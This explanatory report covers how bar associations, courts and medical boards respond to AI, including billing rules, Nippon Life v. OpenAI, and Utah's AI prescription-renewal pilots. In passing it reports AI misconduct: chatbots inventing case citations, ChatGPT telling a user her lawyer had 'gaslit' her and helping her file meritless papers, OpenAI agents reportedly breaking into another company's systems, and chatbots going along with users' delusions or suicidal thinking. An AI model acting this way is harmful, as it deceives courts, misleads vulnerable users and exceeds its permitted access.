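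Professional bodies mostly consulted people within the profession when writing this guidance. The Florida Bar requested comments from its members on *Proposed Advisory Opinion 24-1 Regarding Lawyers' use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, its first opinion on the subject. The New York group responsible for the ethics guidelines consisted of lawyers, a professor and two student interns.

### Billing for time that AI saved

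Bar associations agree most firmly on hourly fees. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time spent writing instructions for the AI and reviewing its output, but not for the hours it saved. In the Alabama bar's example, AI takes ten minutes to draft a brief that would have taken a lawyer four hours. At $300 an hour, those ten minutes plus an hour of review come to $350, instead of $1,200.

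The ABA told lawyers in 1993 that they could not bill for hours they had not worked, and bar associations have since applied that rule to AI. Still, their guidance counts against the view that professional bodies act only to protect their members' incomes, because it tells lawyers to pass the savings from AI on to clients.

Lawyers can still keep some of the gains from AI. The rule limits the hours they can bill but not their hourly rates, though fees must be reasonable. They can also stop billing by the hour. In 2024 the New York City Bar told firms that they might want other fee arrangements to stay competitive, the NY Daily Record (2024) reported. The California bar advises lawyers to consider flat fees for predictable work, "building the time savings created by AI use into their competitive rates". That could mean a lower price or the same price for less work. The ABA was stricter in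 Opinion 512, warning that a lawyer who works much faster with AI may be acting unreasonably by charging the same flat fee as before. It did not say how large a reduction would be enough.

If AI cuts the earlier 10-hour matter to 3 hours, a lawyer billing $300 an hour must charge $900 instead of $3,000. A lawyer who quotes a flat $2,000 for the same work earns about $667 an hour, and the client still saves $1,000. The billing rule gives hourly clients the whole saving, but it preserves hourly billing's weak incentive to adopt AI.

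Other costs also discourage lawyers from adopting AI. According to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*, the New York State Bar Association has also told lawyers not to charge clients for learning a new tool. A busy lawyer who bills $300 an hour and spends 20 hours learning a tool gives up $6,000 in fees. Alabama and California generally treat subscriptions as overhead. California allows a separate charge for AI costs incurred for one client's matter, but only at cost unless the client agrees in writing to a markup.

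### Invented citations

AI systems sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. This became famous in 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Later that year, Colorado suspended a lawyer who had done something similar and then blamed an intern.

Courts have since imposed harsher penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not working and instead publicly reprimanded three lawyers from a large firm, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar. The Alabama bar cites the case as a warning, along with an April 2026 decision by the state's supreme court. In September 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 quotations from past cases in an opening brief were false.

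The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found or suspected material invented by AI. It held 509 cases in early November 2025, and Charlotin was then adding two or three a day. If that pace has held, the total is now between 1,300 and 1,700. Many of the filers had no lawyer, so the number of lawyers disciplined is much smaller. The total is tiny compared with the tens of millions of cases that American state courts receive each year, but it includes only errors that somebody noticed.

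Courts have responded by making lawyers vouch for what they file. Under a New York rule that took effect on 1 June 2026, lawyers may use AI for court papers without disclosing it, but must review each paper carefully and check for themselves that nothing in it is fictitious (New York Unified Court System, *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule*, 2026). Individual judges may still set their own requirements, and the Alabama bar tells lawyers to look these up before every filing.

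Florida's supreme court has responded to AI with a rule that a lawyer's signature on a court paper certifies that the lawyer has verified the legal authorities in it, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch*. LaGrone (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*, reports that people representing themselves must certify the same thing and face sanctions if it is untrue.

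These rules protect clients well, because citing a nonexistent case is a serious error and checking that a case exists takes a few minutes. They do little to slow adoption. A real citation that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, and the California bar warns lawyers that competence involves more than removing fabrications.

### How legal advice became a lawyers' monopoly

A company that offers AI legal help directly to the public faces laws against the unauthorized practice of law, which were first used to control individuals and later to control businesses.

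According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, New Hampshire opened the practice of law to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution opened it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its supreme court refused a brief signed by an unlicensed agent and said the law protected people from the "unskillfulness of pretenders".

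By the end of the nineteenth century, lawyers had stronger competitors. More legal work was happening outside court, in deeds, wills and contracts, and banks, trust companies and title insurers could do it as a sideline. New York barred corporations from practising law in 1909, and Illinois followed in 1917. The ABA set up a committee on unauthorized practice in 1930, and over the next decades bar associations signed agreements with bankers, insurers, accountants and others about who would do which work. These agreements suggest that the restrictions were meant to protect lawyers' business as well as clients. Bar associations abandoned the agreements around 1980 under pressure from antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to divide a market.

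Courts and bar associations were dealing with legal software well before chatbots. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked questions and filled in legal forms, was practising law without a licence. Within months the Texas legislature changed the statute to exempt software and similar products whose sellers state clearly that the products are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The exemption is still in force, and a company could argue that it covers a chatbot. LegalZoom, which sells legal forms online, fought the North Carolina State Bar for years before the two settled in 2015.

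### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

No court has decided whether a general chatbot that gives legal help is practising law. The closest case is a suit by Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in federal court in Chicago, and the facts here are as the company alleges them.

Graciela Dela Torre settled a long-term disability claim with the insurer Nippon in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her that the release prevented it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT said that she had. She dismissed her lawyers, used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, and eventually filed two lawsuits and more than 60 documents. The filings included a made-up citation and unfounded accusations against one of Nippon's lawyers.

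As well as defending itself against Dela Torre, Nippon sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accusing it of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the courts and engaging in the unauthorized practice of law. For the last claim, Nippon relied on Illinois's Attorney Act, which legislators wrote with unlicensed individuals in mind. It did not plead the state's newer law, a 1917 ban on corporations providing legal services, which Kalish calls the obvious fit.

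OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, describing ChatGPT as a helpful tool that widens access to justice. It argues that a system that predicts likely sequences of words cannot have the knowledge or intent that the interference and abuse claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained ChatGPT, is responsible for it and, Nippon alleges, knew of the chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon also cites work by legal scholars who found that AI agents show signs the law usually takes as evidence of intent, such as persistence and changes of strategy. OpenAI answers that persistence is not the same as wanting an outcome. Nippon then filed a report by OpenAI on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, because OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" and as knowing certain facts.

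OpenAI praises ChatGPT's legal work while denying that it can give legal advice, which Kalish considers inconsistent. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, because a law library also helps people without lawyers and has no intentions. The difficulty for OpenAI is that ChatGPT, unlike a library, can read a person's letters and tell her that her lawyer is wrong.

The licensing claim depends less on intent than on who was doing the legal work. Dela Torre was free to represent herself, and if ChatGPT was her tool, she was doing that, as if she had used a book of forms. If OpenAI was advising her, it was like an unlicensed friend who wrote her briefs, which Kalish considers a clear violation. The case was still pending in October 2026.

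This lawsuit is an odd test of a law meant to protect clients, because the person who took the bad advice is not complaining. The plaintiff is the insurer on the other side, which had to pay to answer a stream of meritless filings. That harm is real, but courts can already punish people who file such papers, and a rule against chatbots giving legal advice would also keep that advice from people with good claims.

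### DoNotPay, Upsolve and the states

DoNotPay began in 2015 as a free program for contesting parking tickets and later sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have its AI coach a driver through a traffic hearing by earpiece. He dropped the plan after state bar officials, by his account, threatened prosecution. Lawsuits accused the company of unauthorized practice of law, but a federal judge dismissed one brought by an Illinois law firm because the firm could not show that DoNotPay had harmed it.

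The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, got further against DoNotPay without using licensing law. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. The commission's order, completed in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and barred it from claiming to perform like a real lawyer without evidence. Because the order targets the false claim, a company with proof that its service works could keep selling it, whereas under most states' laws on unauthorized practice proof would be no defence.

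By contrast, Upsolve, a New York non-profit, offers free services and has been open about who provides them. It wanted to train volunteers without law degrees, including a Bronx pastor, to help people sued by debt collectors, mainly by advising them on how to fill in a one-page form supplied by the state. Many defendants in these suits lose automatically because they never respond. Telling someone which boxes to tick is legal advice, so the volunteers could have been prosecuted, and Upsolve sued the state's attorney general in 2022 to prevent this. The trial judge sided with Upsolve, but in September 2025 a federal appeal court set that ruling aside, holding that the judge had applied too demanding a free-speech test, and sent the case back.

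The case did not involve AI, but it matters for AI because the legal advice at issue was about as safe as legal advice can be. The task is simple, the help is free, and people who go without it often lose by default. If the state may forbid a trained pastor to give this advice, it may presumably forbid a chatbot to give it too. Under the protection theory, rules should be loosest for advice like this, but New York's were not.

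Some legislators want tighter rules. A bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2025 would make a company that runs a chatbot liable if the chatbot gave advice that would count as unauthorized practice coming from a person. The company would be liable even if it told users that they were talking to a machine. Under Texas's exemption, by contrast, a clear notice makes the product lawful.

The law on unauthorized practice also covers lawyers' own chatbots. In the Alabama bar's example, a law firm puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions from prospective clients. If the chatbot gives specific advice that no lawyer reviews, and does not make clear that it is not a lawyer, the firm's lawyers may be responsible for unauthorized practice. So even where a technology company can legally buy a law firm, the purchase would not by itself allow it to automate the firm's advice.

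### Who may own a law firm

Most states prohibit outside ownership of law firms, a ban that comes from the ABA's Model Rule 5.4. In 1983 an ABA commission proposed dropping the ban. According to a well-known story, someone at the debate asked whether the department store Sears could then open a law office. The commission's reporter said yes, and the proposal lost. The ABA reaffirmed its opposition to outside ownership in 2022.

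Arizona abolished its rule against outside ownership of law firms from the start of 2021. Firms with outside owners need a licence from the state supreme court and must appoint a lawyer responsible for compliance. Researchers at Stanford Law School counted 19 such firms in 2022 and 136 by the spring of 2025. LegalZoom and the American law arm of the accounting firm KPMG both got licences. Many of the others are personal-injury firms that wanted outside money for advertising and for running large numbers of claims. Eudia, which sells AI to corporate legal departments, opened an Arizona firm in 2025. Arizona still expects licensed people to practise law, so its reform helps to pay for supervised AI but does little for autonomous services.

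Utah's sandbox, which the state supreme court opened in 2020, can also waive the ban on unauthorized practice. Rocket Lawyer, which sells legal documents and advice, joined early, as did Rasa Legal, whose software tells people whether they can clear their criminal records. Software answers this sort of narrow, repetitive question well, and the people asking it can seldom afford a lawyer. But by the Stanford count, the sandbox shrank from 39 participants to 11 after the court tightened the conditions for entry, while Arizona's total rose sevenfold.

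Investors elsewhere have partly avoided the ban by owning management companies that supply law firms with software, staff and offices for a fee, while lawyers own the firms themselves. California passed a law in 2025 to keep Arizona's example from weakening its own ban. The law limits how California lawyers may share fees with outsider-owned firms from other states.

### Garfield, and bars abroad that took AI services to court

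England reserves much less legal work for licensed lawyers than any American state. Only a few activities, such as conducting litigation and speaking in the higher courts, need a licence, and anyone may give legal advice for money. Non-lawyers have been able to own law firms since the early 2010s.

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most English law firms, announced that it had approved Garfield.Law, the first firm to deliver regulated services through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from a £2 reminder letter up to trial. Few solicitors would want such work, since an hour of their time could cost more than many of the debts.

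The regulator barred Garfield's system from suggesting case law, which is where invented citations come from, and required the client's approval for each step. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system does, and the firm must carry the usual insurance. Young planned to check every output at first and later only a sample. If a check takes ten minutes and a solicitor looks at one document in twenty, the average is thirty seconds a document. Under sampling, no licence-holder would approve each case, so Garfield would be an autonomous AI service with a licensed firm responsible for it. In most American states, Young could not have given a non-lawyer co-founder a stake in a law firm, and unreviewed letters of advice would have been a problem with the bar.

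South Korea's bar took a harder line against a similar arrangement. In March 2024 the law firm Daeryook & Aju launched a free chatbot, built on an AI start-up's system, that answered legal questions at any hour. The Korean Bar Association opened disciplinary proceedings, objecting, among other things, that the service brought a company of non-lawyers into the business of legal advice. The firm shut the chatbot down that October. The association had earlier punished 123 lawyers for joining LawTalk, a website that matches clients with lawyers, but the justice ministry cancelled those penalties in 2023. LawTalk made lawyers easier to compare but gave no legal advice, and its users still hired a licensed lawyer, so it is hard to see how the penalties protected them.

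In Germany, the Hamburg bar association sued the publisher Wolters Kluwer over Smartlaw, which builds contracts from customers' answers to a questionnaire, and lost. A Cologne court banned the service in 2019, but an appeal court reversed the ban, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the reversal in 2021. It reasoned that the program assembles standard clauses for typical situations and does not examine an individual's case. That reasoning protects form-filling software but offers little protection for a chatbot that reads a tenant's letters and says what to do next.

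### Complaints about unlicensed help

Bars defend all these restrictions as protection for the public, but enforcers have reported few cases of harm. Around 1980, Deborah Rhode, a scholar of legal ethics, surveyed the bodies that enforced unauthorized-practice law. Only about 2 percent of the matters they reported both came from a customer and involved a specific injury. Lawyers and the bars themselves brought most of the rest. Rhode and Lucy Ricca repeated the survey in 2014, and most of the enforcers who replied could not recall a case of serious harm to the public in the past year.

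Utah has better figures because firms in its sandbox must report the services they deliver and the complaints of harm they receive. They have reported roughly one complaint for every several thousand services.

This evidence is inconclusive, because clients who cannot judge legal work may not know that it harmed them. If there is one complaint per 5,000 services, and only one injured client in twenty complains, then one service in 250 did some harm. Whether that is high depends on how often lawyers harm clients in the same kind of work, and nobody publishes that figure per service. Utah also screened its participants, so its record is better evidence of how careful firms perform under supervision than of what would happen if the state simply repealed the ban.

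The strongest evidence for the bars' position comes from immigration. In much of Latin America a *notario* is a senior lawyer, while an American notary public only witnesses signatures, and swindlers have used the confusion to sell worthless or ruinous immigration filings. Victims often fear the authorities too much to report the fraud, so complaint figures understate the harm. Fraud is illegal whoever commits it, though, and the FTC needed no licensing law to act against DoNotPay. A licensing law lets prosecutors act faster, because they have to show only that the seller had no licence and do not have to wait for a harmed client who is willing to testify.

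## How have medical boards responded to AI?

Medical boards began with much the same rule as the bar associations. A doctor may use AI but is responsible for the result. Delegates from the country's 70 medical and osteopathic boards adopted this rule in spring 2024 through their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). The harder question is whether software may treat a patient without a doctor approving each decision. In Utah, another part of the state government decided this, and the medical board learned of the decision afterwards.

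### The doctor answers for the tool

The FSMB's 2024 policy treats AI as a tool that a doctor chooses to use. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why, and one who departs from it should record the reason. Accepting a recommendation without any reasoning may fall below the standard of care even when the patient does well. In its summary of the policy, FSMB (2024) also recommended compulsory AI training and offered guidance meant to ease liability fears that might hold back useful technology.

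This rule favours software whose work a doctor can check quickly. A doctor who has just seen a patient can read an AI-written note of the visit in a minute and catch a wrong dose. The rule fits badly when the software detects something the doctor cannot see, such as a sign of heart disease in a normal-looking heart trace, because the doctor is then responsible for a judgment they cannot check. The rule may also nudge doctors towards agreeing with the software, because a doctor who wrongly overrides it leaves a written record of doing so.

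The policy doesn't cover autonomous AI services, because it assumes that a doctor chose the tool. The FSMB took up that gap two years later. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will write a report and draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards, focusing mainly on AI that works with little or no direct supervision. The group will examine chatbots sold directly to patients, AI inside hospital record systems, regulatory sandboxes, and what standard of care should apply to AI tools. The standard of care may be the hardest part, because boards judge a doctor by what a competent doctor would have done and have no equivalent for software.

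Like the American Bar Association's model rules, the guidelines will bind nobody until a state adopts them. The FSMB's delegates approved the 2024 policy at their annual spring meeting, so they probably cannot approve a new one before spring 2027.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also agree to a waiver. For medicine that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which is in the Department of Commerce, as is the office, and the medical board's consent is not needed.

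Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells $39 video visits with doctors, was the first company to use the scheme for prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has signatures dated 23 and 24 October 2025. Deseret News (2026) reported that the service went live in December. The state announced it on 6 January 2026.

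A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. The patient then answers questions about why they take the drug, whether it works, its side effects, what else they take and whether their health has changed. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI system. Otherwise the case goes to a Utah-licensed doctor who works with Doctronic. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for that doctor at any point. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note on the scheme by the law firm Dinsmore.

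The software may renew prescriptions for only about 190 listed drugs, and it may not start a drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, as well as injections and short courses of antibiotics. It includes statins, blood-pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives, along with vitamin D, ibuprofen and other products sold without a prescription in the United States. It also included three drugs that reduce blood clotting, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can sometimes cause dangerous ones.

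The state's main concession was the division's promise not to pursue Doctronic for practising without a licence as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The promise also covers doctors who only lend their names to the renewals and have no contact with the patient. A renewal can therefore carry the name of a doctor whom the state has agreed not to discipline over it, which is close to the reverse of the FSMB's rule. Injured patients can still sue, because the agreement does not affect private claims.

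Doctors' involvement shrinks in stages. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The agreement lasts twelve months from signing and can be extended once, for up to a year, so Doctronic needed an extension to continue past October 2026.

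### The board's letter and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), eight doctors and three physician assistants, wrote to the AI office asking it to suspend the program immediately. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, and that without one patients may stay on an outdated or poorly chosen drug for months or years.

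The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the division and the AI office argued that the pilot was already operating at the standard of care, because a doctor still approved every renewal. They reminded the members that the board serves "in an advisory capacity". A footnote added that writing a joint letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the intent of the state's open-meetings law. They also offered to show the board the pilot's data and to take its views on later proposals. The board's chair, Alan Smith, described the exchange less warmly to the Associated Press. "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it" was how he summed up the state's message, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

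The state's reason for refusing was sound while doctors still approved each renewal, but it did not address the medical board's main concern, which was what would happen once they stopped. The two sides also disagreed about who had vetted the plan. The state said several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. Perrone reported that the five-member board overseeing the program consists of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

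The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller answer in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, on whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's medical records. The office argued that ordinary renewals get less scrutiny than the board implied. Doctors covering for a colleague often clear refill requests from a queue with little individual review. Most states let pharmacists give an emergency refill when they cannot reach the prescriber, which in Utah can be a 30-day supply. A strict records rule would also burden patients without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate. The office instead required Doctronic to recommend that patients share their records or have a free video visit, and to log the reason if a patient declines both.

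The office conceded that records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles. It replied that Doctronic's list already excludes the drugs for which records would matter most. That is hard to accept, because the same memo gives metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as an example of a medicine for which recent kidney tests are relevant.

Still, critics on the medical and pharmacy boards won many concessions on the details. The office proposed taking flecainide off the list and making the software ask about signs of bleeding before it renews a drug that reduces clotting. Patients on those drugs would get 30 days' supply at first and see a doctor at about day 90. The software would not be allowed to renew short courses of steroids by itself. The office also wanted Doctronic to remove the clause in its terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for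 medical malpractice" and, for renewals, to lift its cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

That last change may restrain the company more than any licensing rule. At $4 a renewal, one $100,000 claim uses up the income from 25,000 renewals.

### What the Doctronic results show

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the main figures. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91 percent of the time. If the reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate. The software referred the other 28 percent of requests to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31 percent of those referrals overcautious.

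Out of 100 renewal requests, the software would recommend approving about 72. The first doctor would want more information on 6 or 7 of those, and about 2 would still be in doubt after the second opinion. The software would refer the other 28 to a doctor, though about 9 of them would not need one. When doctors asked for more information, they usually wanted something like a confirmatory lab result, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

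These numbers are encouraging but have several weaknesses. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. The 97 percent figure counts agreement with either of two doctors. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, because both the doctor and the software can miss a problem the patient never mentioned. The pilot agreement doesn't set up a comparison group of ordinary renewals, so the pilot cannot settle the dispute between the board and the state over how carefully doctors review refills now.

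About three months after the service began, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers found ways to misuse the system, but the office judged that its guardrails kept the risk to ordinary users low. A clean record over a small number of patients is weak evidence of safety. If 250 patients use the service without serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 80, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 1,250 such patients, the figure would be about 1 in 400. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take some 30,000 patients without serious harm. Until doctors stop approving renewals in advance, the record measures the software and the doctor together.

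In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first stage. The agreement requires doctors to check every renewal for the 1,000 patients in the second stage, but Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check 10 percent of cases. If that is the current plan, the state has given up most of the evidence the second stage was supposed to produce.

The results also give a rough estimate of how much doctors' time the scheme could save. Suppose the software keeps passing on 28 of every 100 requests, doctors check 5 to 10 percent of the rest, and every request takes a doctor the same time. Doctors would then handle 32 to 35 of every 100 requests, and each could cover about three times as many. If Doctronic eliminated the overcautious referrals, doctors would handle about a quarter of requests and could cover four times as many. At that point, referrals would limit the saving more than these checks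 would. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more.

### Psychiatric drugs, acne and about forty proposals

Utah signed a second agreement in mid-March 2026, with Legion Health, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Legion's software renews drugs for depression and anxiety, but not antipsychotics or controlled drugs, and it must hand over to a human at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the software passes only if doctors agree with more than 98 percent of its decisions on the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000 (at most nine).

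Doctronic's agreement lists the same kind of measure but sets no required figure, and its 91 percent would have failed Legion's 99 percent test. That test may be too strict, though. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's software about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, few human doctors would pass Legion's test.

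In October 2026 Utah let software start a treatment for the first time. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health's app prescribes acne creams and gels to adults, from $4.99 a month. The app uses photographs of the face and answers to structured questions, and can choose only from pre-approved treatments. It does not treat severe acne or prescribe pills. Nolla says doctors agree with the app's recommendations more than 96 percent of the time, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

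| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Renews about 190 common drugs | Renews some psychiatric drugs | Starts and refills acne creams and gels |
| Doctor approves each case first | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctor checks each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients, checked daily |
| After that | 5 to 10 percent, monthly | Random sample, monthly | Sample, weekly |

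The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applied lessons from the spring in its 2026 agreement with Nolla, which forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm and requires it to submit its terms of service for review before launch. Nolla also worked with the medical board before launch, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. One weakness is that the company's chief medical adviser is on the team of doctors overseeing the pilot.

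Acne is a good test of what boards want because the danger is small and patients can see the result. Pharmacies already sell one acne gel, low-strength adapalene, without a prescription. If the Utah board accepts Nolla's later stages while still resisting automatic renewal of blood thinners, that will fit the protection theory. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027, so the outcome may not be known for some time.

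The state approved two more pilots at the same time. One, from August AI, would renew routine prescriptions, and the other, from Expect Fitness, would design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. Neither had begun by 8 October. Vaidya (2026) noted in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually run without a human reviewing each case. In its slides, the state mentions about 40 further proposals and asks the board to help evaluate them.

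### What doctors' associations and patient groups want

The American Medical Association (AMA) took the firmest position of the doctors' groups. On 9 June 2026 its delegates told its leaders to lobby for laws requiring that AI tools be "used at the direction of the treating physician", according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a blog's copy of a MedPage Today report. The AMA's rule would exclude the later stages, in which Doctronic renews prescriptions without that direction, however good the results were. One delegate described an AI program that mistook a patient's haemoglobin level of 11.2 for a blood-sugar measure and diagnosed diabetes. The American Academy of Family Physicians preferred more study to an immediate resolution, and the delegates also ordered a study of how states might license autonomous AI.

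The American College of Physicians, which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, was more open to changing its position in response to evidence. In a letter to the Utah board on 25 June, it opposed autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence showed them to be safe, effective and fair (American College of Physicians, 2026). It wanted to know whether the software misses things that matter, as well as how often it agrees with a doctor. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. That warning also applies to the FSMB's rule and to the pilot's first stage, where the safeguard is a doctor reading the software's recommendation.

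The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations wrote to the FSMB on 30 July, asking it to get state boards to oppose AI renewals until regulators had reviewed whether the practice was legal and safe. They wanted a licensed clinician to review each patient's circumstances, with records showing when clinicians overrule the software. They also argued that state technology offices should defer to medical boards on clinical questions. Few of the signatories earn money from prescribing, which counts against the view that only doctors' incomes are at stake. But the signatories include unions and a professional body for social workers, whose members have their own reasons to worry about automation.

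The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, attributes the resistance to money. Its health policy director, Adam Meier, told Perrone that whoever goes first will meet opposition because of "economic interests" and concerns about jobs. That explanation is weak for refills alone, because doctors usually earn nothing for renewing a prescription between visits, and many complain about the work. Doctronic's proposal cites an AMA article on how doctors could save two hours a day by writing prescriptions for a full year. Doctors do lose money if patients stop making the visits that a refill used to require, and Oskowitz has talked of handing over test orders and the reading of results as well. Doctors worried about their income would therefore have more reason to oppose the precedent that automated refills set than the refills themselves.

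Doctronic justifies the pilot by pointing to patients who go without their medicine. Matt Pavelle, the other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed drugs causes 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and blamed friction in getting prescriptions for about 30 percent of the problem. His examples of friction include being unable to afford the drug, which a faster renewal does not fix. Even so, a modest improvement across millions of patients could outweigh a small number of errors. This is a serious argument for running the pilot, but the pilot has not yet produced the evidence of benefits needed to support it.

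### Licences for software

Several proposals would replace temporary waivers with a permanent licence for AI. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues argued in 2025 that states should consider licensing clinical AI somewhat as they license people. Bressman told Perrone that Utah had effectively given a medical licence to something non-human, and should have demanded data on refills first. Doctronic instead offered a study, written by its own staff, that compared the software's diagnoses with doctors' in 500 telehealth consultations, a different task from handling refills.

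A 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, summarised in IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), argues that existing rules suit fixed products, whereas clinical AI keeps changing. It favours a licence that depends on continuing evaluation. Utah's officials have sketched a similar approach for their medical board, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division could then discipline it.

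The comparison with a human licence is useful but limited. A board would learn less from examining software than from examining a doctor, because an update can change the software overnight. A flaw in a widely used system also reaches every patient with the same combination of drugs, whereas a bad doctor harms only their own patients. On the other hand, a board could see every decision the software made, which it cannot do with a doctor. One software licence could also serve a whole state, which would mostly remove the cap on supply that raises professional incomes.

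Some model bills written for state legislatures are meant to stop medical boards from blocking AI. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. This requirement might not change much where doctors are united, since the 11 signatories in Utah made up 79 percent of their board, enough for a two-thirds or three-quarters vote. The August version, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), creates three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy, and guarantees applicants a decision within 90 days of a complete application. An alternative version requires no clinical AI board. ALEC, a group that drafts bills for conservative state legislators, has its own *Clinical AI Services Act*, which would license the company that operates the AI. Its stated aim is to protect public health rather than the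 "economic interests of traditional healthcare professions".

Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, Perrone reported, and many such bills follow Cicero's template. In Congress, Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI count as a prescriber under federal drug law if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it.

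### Limits on AI therapy

Some states have moved the other way on mental health. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists there may use AI for scheduling, notes and similar support, but AI may not conduct therapy, and a therapist must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar law in 2025. Utah instead regulates mental-health chatbots, mainly by requiring them to disclose that they are not human and by limiting what companies do with users' data.

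The Illinois law is a clear example of a legislature reserving work for licence-holders in response to AI. It can be defended on safety grounds, because a person in crisis may not be able to judge the advice, and chatbots have sometimes gone along with a user's delusions or suicidal thinking. But the law covers services that companies offer as therapy, so it would ban a company's tested product for depression but probably not an untested general chatbot whose user decides to talk about their depression.

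### What boards do not control

Even a board that wanted to approve an autonomous prescriber could not do it alone, and neither could a state.

| Control | Who holds it | What it decides | Can Utah waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and telehealth rules | State law, enforced by the licensing division | Whether the state may punish unlicensed practice | Yes |
| Malpractice | Courts | Who pays when a patient comes to harm | Utah chose to leave it in force |
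| Device rules | FDA | Whether software needs federal review before sale | No |
| Prescription rules | Federal drug law | Whose order a pharmacy may fill | No |
| Controlled drugs | Drug Enforcement Administration | Who may prescribe opioids and similar drugs | No |
| Payment | Medicare and private insurers | Whether anyone besides the patient pays | No |

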